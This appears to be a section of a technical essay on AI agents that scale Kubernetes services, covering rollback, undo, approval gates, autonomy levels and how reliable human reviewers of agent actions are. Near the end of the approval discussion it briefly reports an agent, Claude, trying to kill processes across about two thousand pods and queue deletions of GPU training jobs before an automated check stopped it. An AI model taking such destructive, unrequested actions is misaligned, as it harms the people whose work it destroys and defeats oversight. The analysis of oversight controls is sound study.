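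Changes in traffic confuse this comparison. If demand drops to 380 while the agent waits, every request succeeds and the new replica appears to have worked, but the original eight could have handled that load. One correction is to subtract what the old set-up would have served at the new demand:

$$G = X_{\text{after}} - \min(D_{\text{after}},\ X_{\text{max}})$$

Here $X_{\text{after}}$ is the throughput after the change, $D_{\text{after}}$ is the demand at that time, and $X_{\text{max}}$ is the service's maximum throughput before the change, which was 400. At a demand of 600, the useful replica gives a gain of 50 and the useless one gives 0. At a demand of 380, both give 0, so the test is inconclusive and the agent has to wait for more traffic or remove the replica to save money.

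The formula doesn't cover latency, which an agent can compare only between periods of similar traffic. For a resize, the operator can change half the pods and compare the two halves over the same period. This doesn't work for an added replica, because the new pod takes load off all the others.

The observation window has to be longer than the start-up, warm-up and measurement delays described earlier, or a useful replica will appear to have no effect. In the Incident-Arena benchmark, Fu and colleagues stop the agent, then measure the service for 180 seconds and compare the results with figures recorded when it was healthy. The measurement starts at the beginning of a load cycle, so an agent can't improve its result by finishing when load is low.

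A longer window catches more delayed failures, but it also gives the original problem more time to disappear on its own. The background disturbances in Clark and colleagues' noisy tests lasted two minutes each. An agent that added a replica during one and checked three minutes later would see a recovery it hadn't caused. Fu and colleagues guard against this by accepting a task only if the fault persists when nothing is done. Operators can't test that during a real incident, but they can look up how often the same alert has cleared without action. If it usually clears on its own within ten minutes, a recovery after the agent's change is weak evidence that the change worked.

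Some repairs work at first but don't last. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair was durable, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up. The checks come from different mixes of tasks, so the figures don't follow the same repairs through successive stages. An agent that resizes running pods without changing their template would fail a durability check as soon as Kubernetes replaced those pods. Clean-up for a capacity agent would include removing surplus replicas after the incident.

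### The no-regression rule in Stratus

Stratus, one of the agents in Clark and colleagues' tests, decides whether to keep a change by scoring the state of the whole system. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state as

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of violated service-level agreements, $L$ the number of unhealthy nodes, and the weights are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity.

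The agent groups up to 20 commands into a transaction. It records the state, runs the commands and calculates the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them all. Chen and colleagues call this transactional no-regression.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent scales a service down to zero, installs a new program version and starts three replicas. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the agent keeps the change. With a bad version, severity goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues treat the intermediate values as hidden because Stratus's other agents never act on them. Customers would still experience the disruption, including the time with no replicas.

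The paper proves that severity, measured between transactions, never rises above its level when the agent detected the failure. Each transaction either leaves severity no higher or restores the state it started from, and reading data changes nothing. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent writes at a time. Stratus enforces the second assumption with a lock on its own agents, but that lock wouldn't stop the HPA or an engineer from making changes.

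The proof also doesn't account for changes in traffic. If traffic doubles while Stratus is reading logs, severity can rise above its starting value without any action by the agent. If it doubles during a transaction, Stratus may undo a repair that was helping.

To make undo possible, Stratus refuses any command it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Before each change, it saves the affected object's current state on a stack, and to undo a transaction it restores these states in reverse order. If the agent raises a replica count from 4 to 6 and then to 10, the stack holds 4 and 6. Restoring the newest first returns the count to 6 and then to 4, whereas the opposite order would leave it at 6. The undo agent follows this procedure without making any judgements of its own.

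Ineffective scaling passes the no-regression rule, because a useless replica leaves severity unchanged and the score doesn't include cost. The score also counts violations without measuring their size, so a p99 that rises from 504 ms to five seconds may not change it. Stratus partly compensates with a separate success test, which checks whether the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and components are healthy. In the version Chen and colleagues evaluated, the agent undoes an unsuccessful attempt before trying another, so it would remove the useless replica unless the service recovered for another reason during the check.

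### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of undo by switching it off. They used GPT-4o and the repair problems from two benchmarks:

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after undoing the failed attempt | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing it | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Makes one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

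On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Chen and colleagues explain that without undo, failed repairs left the system in a worse state, which made later attempts harder. On ITBench, undo didn't change the success rate, mainly because pod restarts alone can clear eight of the problems. Undo therefore seems to matter most when a failed attempt damages the system.

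This is unusually direct evidence for a safeguard, because the researchers removed only the undo. But it comes from 13 problems and a 2024 model. The 69.2% was also the best result from five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The other four gave 33.3% to 56.4%, still above the 23.1% without undo.

Stratus retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%. A run took 812 seconds on average, compared with 73 for a single attempt. On a live service, each failed attempt would affect customers until the agent reversed it.

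Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's leading repair rate in SREGym to undo-and-retry, though they didn't test Stratus without it. Under noise, Stratus often ran out of time, and its repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. It also averaged 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, down from 3.8, so undo-and-retry had less chance to help.

Undoing a bad change also doesn't correct the reasoning that led to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on general tasks. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

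An agent that retries after a rollback needs to remember what it has already tried. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's files, running programs and supported remote changes but keeps a separate record of failed attempts. Using it added 1% to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks.

### When the agent doesn't know whether its change happened

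Suppose an agent asks for another replica, Kubernetes adds it, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the agent assumes the request failed and sends it again, it may add a second replica. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault with two small open models on 12 workflows, including cloud operations and payments. Every trial was run twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

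With simple retries, 53.3% of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. The cloud workflow and two others produced no duplicates, which Sah and colleagues attribute to operations that overwrite the same state or to database constraints that block a repeat.

Commands that set a value are safer to retry than commands that change it by an amount. If a service has eight replicas and an agent sends "set the count to nine" twice, the service ends up with nine, whereas sending "add one" twice gives ten. The standard Kubernetes scale command sets a value, but a tool that reads the current count and adds one on every attempt would lose this protection.

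### What restoring the settings leaves behind

Kubernetes can return a replica count or CPU size to its old value, but some effects of the change will remain:

| Effect that remains | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost in-memory state | Shopping baskets held only in a pod that the change replaced |
| Cold caches | A restarted cache that has to reload its data from the database |
| Dropped requests | Orders that timed out while the service was too small |
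| Money spent | Machines that the node autoscaler added for surplus pods |
| An overloaded database | Retries that continue after the extra connections have gone |

Even a small rollback can cause a new incident if it empties a cache. In the earlier example, the cache serves 90% of 3,000 requests per second, and the database handles the other 300, which is its limit. Suppose the cache is spread over four pods, each holding a quarter of the data. If a rollback restarts one pod and it comes back empty, the share of requests that miss the cache rises from 10% to 32.5%, and the database receives 975 requests per second.

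The rollback itself can cause such restarts. Reversing one of ARBITER's CPU resizes through the pod template, for example, replaces the pods a second time. Restoring the previous setting also can't undo a pod's eviction, which Habibi and Leon-Garcia warn can do harm when the service depends on a warm cache.

When software can't reverse an effect, a further action can sometimes compensate for it. For example, Planarian saves the original values of database rows that an agent changes so that it can write them back later. Similarly, a company can refund a duplicate payment. Neither method recovers a request that timed out.

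### When reversal does harm

Rolling back a capacity increase is dangerous while the service is still working through a backlog. Suppose 36,000 requests are waiting, new ones arrive at 280 per second, and an agent has raised the replica count from six to ten. At 50 requests per second each, ten replicas shrink the backlog by 220 per second and would clear it in under three minutes. After one minute, 22,800 requests are still waiting and latency is far above the SLO. A trigger based only on latency would fire and restore six replicas, even though the scaling was working. The backlog would then shrink by only 20 per second and take another 19 minutes to clear, instead of less than two with ten replicas.

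The rollback trigger should check whether the backlog is shrinking, and the agent should keep the extra replicas until the backlog is gone. Removing them one at a time is then safer than removing them all at once, because the agent can stop if latency rises.

Restoring a lower memory limit carries a similar risk. If an agent raised the limit from 512 MiB to 1 GiB and the program now uses 800 MiB, going back to 512 MiB can get the container killed. Reversing the increase needs the same checks as any other memory cut, even though the increase itself was safe.

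Undoing a cut adds capacity, which is usually safer than removing it, so the rollback trigger can act sooner. But recording the old setting doesn't reserve the machines it needs. If an agent cuts a service from ten replicas to six and another team's pods fill the freed space, restoring the count to ten leaves four pods pending. To keep a cut reversible, an operator has to leave that space free until the observation window closes, which delays the savings.

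## Human approval, and whether a language model should decide at all

Caps, gates and rollback work without a person. Many operators also want an engineer to review a change before it reaches customers, and some would rather keep language models out of the decision.

### Five degrees of autonomy

The table shows how much an agent might do by itself when the checkout service from the earlier examples slows down.

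| Degree | What the agent does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects metrics, logs and recent changes | Finds the cause and makes the change |
| Recommend | Names a cause and suggests a ninth replica | Decides, then makes the change |
| Propose a reviewed configuration change | Edits the replica count in the repository and asks for a review | Reviews and merges the edit |
| Act after approval | Prepares the command and waits | Approves or refuses |
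| Act alone within bounds | Adds the replica, up to a cap | Reads the report afterwards |

Published scales of agent autonomy differ in detail. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's operations with five levels. At the highest level, an agent manages a whole incident and changes its strategy as it goes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the person's role, from operator to observer.

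A reviewed configuration change is slower than a direct command, but it keeps the repository and the cluster in sync, so a tool like Flux won't undo the change. AWS describes a setup where a coding agent turns the operations agent's plan into a pull request, a developer approves it, and the usual deployment pipeline applies it.

### What current products do by default

Azure SRE Agent comes closest to acting alone. The approval requirement mentioned earlier is only its fallback setting. According to Microsoft's undated documentation, each incident response plan and each scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to autonomous, although Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents. If a team creates a response plan and doesn't change the mode, the agent can restart or resize a production service without approval, as long as its permissions allow it. The same applies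 to a nightly scheduled task that looks for savings.

Amazon is more cautious. When it introduced directed actions on 25 August 2026, it disabled by default those that create or modify resources, according to AWS's *What's new*. Once an administrator enables them, an operator must approve every change. According to the documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent will not perform some operations even with approval, including deleting a virtual machine and launching one that carries its own access role, both of which can change capacity.

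Google's agents for customers do less by themselves. On 22 April 2026, Google Cloud introduced proactive agents that investigate alerts without making changes (*Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*). They are in private preview, and an administrator has to enable them. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Google's observability agent for databases can carry out a repair once engineers approve it.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, asks for approval once per service instead of once per change. According to Datadog's *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, its autoscaler shows a recommendation and starts acting on a service only after the user enables it there. From then on, it changes replica counts and pod sizes by itself. The cost-saving template allows anything from 1 to 100 replicas and can remove half of them every two minutes, so an engineer who accepts it has approved a very wide range in advance.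 (The autoscaler works from usage metrics and event signals, which makes it closer to the HPA than to a tool-using agent.)

### What an approver adds, and what waiting costs

An engineer may know things that no check covers. In the example of the shop whose database is nearly out of connections, a ninth replica is within every cap and quota, but an engineer who remembers the database's connection limit can refuse it. Engineers also know about upcoming events that last month's usage doesn't show, such as a sale that starts at noon or a failover drill on Saturday.

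Approval also makes someone responsible for the change. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that many developers on Reddit complained that the AWS agent had no accountability model when it became generally available. AWS's audit log now records which operator approved each action, but not whether they understood the change.

The main drawback of human approval is delay. If a service that can answer 400 requests per second is receiving 600, a five-minute wait for an engineer means another 60,000 requests queue or fail. During the 4.2 seconds that ARBITER spent on a model call, only 840 would. The cluster also keeps changing during the wait, so the software has to repeat its checks after the approval.

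The approver may also know less than the agent. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. starts with a summary the agent wrote after reading logs for ten minutes. If the agent has blamed the wrong service, its summary will probably make the wrong repair look reasonable, and checking it properly means repeating the investigation. A better approval request would include facts the engineer can verify quickly, such as the database's connection count. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want every tool agents use to support a dry run, which predicts the effect of a command without running it.

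### How well people review an agent's actions

Every plan in ARBITER's experiments needed approval, but Habibi and Leon-Garcia had their test software approve each plan that passed the validator. The experiments therefore don't test human judgement, and the repair time of about 79 seconds in the faulty-release tests includes no wait for an engineer.

The closest measurement comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt partway through a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

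An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic sells the coding agent and published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for the checkout service would probably be more careful. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, whereas adding a ninth replica looks harmless, so an automated check would probably catch far fewer than 89% of mistaken capacity changes.

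Data from ordinary use suggests that the form of an approval request matters. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but they seem to read a plan more closely than a single command. An operations agent should therefore ask for approval of one complete repair, including its rollback, instead of a series of commands. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

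Automated checks are useful for infrastructure too. In an internal session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Which changes are worth the wait

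Whether approval is worth its delay depends on how much damage a bad change could do. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's proposals are harmful and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those. If a harmful change costs $H$ and delaying a good one costs $L$, approval is worthwhile when

$$p\,c\,H > (1-p)\,L$$

Suppose the five-minute delay loses 60,000 requests and one proposal in ten is harmful. With a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful proposals, approval saves more requests than it loses only if a harmful change would lose more than 675,000 requests, which is about 19 minutes of complete outage at 600 requests per second. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about 110 minutes.

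An agent can reasonably add one replica without asking, because an extra replica will rarely do that much damage. Halving the memory limit of every checkout pod could do that much, and a change meant to save money can usually wait until morning, so $L$ is close to zero. This favours requiring human approval for reductions and for changes that affect many services, even if the reviewer is imperfect.

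### Rules or a language model as the planner

The proposal can come from hand-written rules or a language model. ARBITER allows a direct comparison because both planners receive the same incident summary and choose from the same four actions.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia saved the summaries from ten faulty-release runs and gave each one to three Claude models. In all 30 cases, the model chose a rollback, as the rules had, and named the same earlier version of the program.

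| Model | Average time per call | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 s | $0.0023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 s | $0.0074 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.7 s | $0.0410 |

Perfect agreement was easy to achieve here. A rollback was the right answer every time, and the summaries listed the recent release, so a program that always restored the previous version would also have scored 30 out of 30. The models also chose the same type of action as the rules for three summaries from a different application, a demonstration online shop. These results suggest that a model can replace the rules in simple cases, but they show no advantage in doing so.

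The cost per call hardly matters for a system that plans only when something has gone wrong, but it matters more for continuous control. A controller that called a model every 30 seconds, as SAIR does, would make 2,880 calls a day. At the prices in the table, those calls would cost between $6.62 and $118, whereas the HPA's formula costs practically nothing to run.

Rules are also easier to test and audit. An engineer can read ARBITER's 240-second rule for recent releases, predict what it will do, and rerun the same tests after every edit. A model may give different answers to the same incident, and each new version needs to be retested. Fixed rules can also perform well. The rule-based Runbook came second in SRE-Marathon.

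The argument for using models is that they can handle incidents nobody wrote a rule for. Microsoft, arguing for its own agent, objects that scripts run the same action regardless of context. That criticism is fair for a script that restarts a service whenever an alert fires, but not for ARBITER's rules, which consider context. The important comparison is how each planner handles evidence that the rules ignore.

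ARBITER's one example of this is the noisy-neighbour incident described earlier, in which the rules chose more CPU and the models chose to move the pod. The rules rank their options by

$$\text{score} = \text{confidence} - 0.2 \times \text{cost}$$

If the cost is each action's budget (0.1 CPU or one eviction), the scores of 0.83 for more CPU and 0.52 for moving the pod correspond to confidences of 0.85 and 0.72. The rules would then have chosen more CPU even without a penalty for evictions, because they did not use the list of neighbouring programs.

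The models did use that list, which the researchers had written by hand. But they chose eviction only after the prompt described it, even though it was already a permitted action. An engineer who can write that description could also write a rule. A model's potential advantage is that the engineer describes each remedy once, without listing every combination of evidence that calls for it. One incident isn't enough to tell how large that advantage is.

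A team could use rules for familiar incidents and call a model for the rest. ARBITER's rules would first need a way to flag unfamiliar incidents, because when no specific rule applies, they still score the general options and pick one.

### What practitioners recommend

The practitioners quoted here agree that ordinary software should carry out the change, but disagree about how much the AI should decide. In KubeFM's *AI-Driven Kubernetes Resource Management* (2026), Nic Vermande of ScaleOps, which sells automated resource management, argues that fixed code should handle time-critical operations such as placing pods on nodes or enforcing a disruption budget. Vermande would use AI to recognise patterns, such as whether growing memory use is a leak or a daily cycle, and to make recommendations. People would keep control of live incidents and anything else the system hasn't been validated on.

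Google gives its agent more authority during incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, which investigates production alerts and selects a repair. A person has to approve critical operations, but the agent acts alone on minor incidents. It can't run commands directly. A separate control layer does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress. If the risk looks too high, the layer sends the request to an engineer. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button".

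Google sells AI models and cloud services, so it has a commercial interest too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often it chose the right repair.

Part of the disagreement comes from the different jobs these systems do. ScaleOps mainly removes waste, and that work can be delayed. In KubeFM's *Bank-Grade Kubernetes Automation* (2026), Vermande says that such automation should pause near an incident or failover, because past usage is a poor guide at those times. AI Operator exists to shorten incidents, so pausing it during one would defeat its purpose. A team can apply both views by having its agent stop trimming resources when an incident begins but still letting it add a few replicas.

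An agent can also be useful without permission to change anything. In a controlled comparison at Google, the average time to mitigate an incident fell by 10% when on-call engineers were shown a suggested cause and steps to verify it. The gain is modest, but an agent limited to suggestions can't make a bad change itself.

### Widening an agent's authority in stages

Microsoft recommends two to four weeks in approval mode. After that, a team can switch a trigger to autonomous mode if it consistently approves the agent's proposals for that trigger. But if reviewers approve almost everything by habit, consistent approval is poor evidence that the proposals were good. The mode also applies to a whole response plan, so the agent could later choose an action that nobody saw during the trial, unless the team restricts the agent's permissions or tools.

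*An open standard*, from NeuBird, another vendor of operations agents, requires more than 94% accuracy in finding root causes, limits on the damage an action can do, and automatic rollback. Diagnostic accuracy is a better measure than approval, but agents often choose an invalid repair after a correct diagnosis. Google's stricter standard counts a repair as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-verified answer, down to the program and version, and widens an agent's authority only for specific, well-defined scenarios.

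A short trial also contains few incidents. If an agent handles $n$ similar incidents without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. After 20 successes, the failure rate could still be about 14%. It takes 59 to bring that figure down to 5%, and 299 for 1%. A service with five incidents a week would produce only 10 to 20 during Microsoft's trial period.

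For a single action, such as adding one replica to the checkout service, a team could require the following record:

| Before the agent may... | The team should have... |
|---|---|
| Recommend during live incidents | Recommendations it made silently during earlier incidents, compared with the repairs that worked |
| Act after approval | Cases where engineers later confirmed the cause, the service and the amount, and a rollback they have tested |
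| Act alone within bounds | About 60 approved changes in a row that measurably helped customers |
| Act within wider bounds | A new record for the larger changes, still under approval |

Silent recommendations are safe to collect but hard to judge, because when the engineer chooses a different action, nobody can observe what the recommended one would have done. Approved changes are better evidence if the team measures throughput and latency after each one. The team can also test its reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a bad proposal that the software will never carry out. If the reviewers approve most of these, their approvals shouldn't count towards the agent's record.

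Vermande considers it safe to fully automate trimming a memory request that has been idle for weeks, but also warns against removing capacity that is only rarely used. A few weeks of usage data isn't always enough to tell idle capacity from rarely used capacity, so a person should still set the minimum, however long the agent's track record.

The team should also return the agent to approval mode whenever it gets a new model, a rewritten prompt or a redesigned service to manage. Each of these can change how often the agent is right, so its old record no longer applies, and it should stay in approval mode until it has built up a new one.
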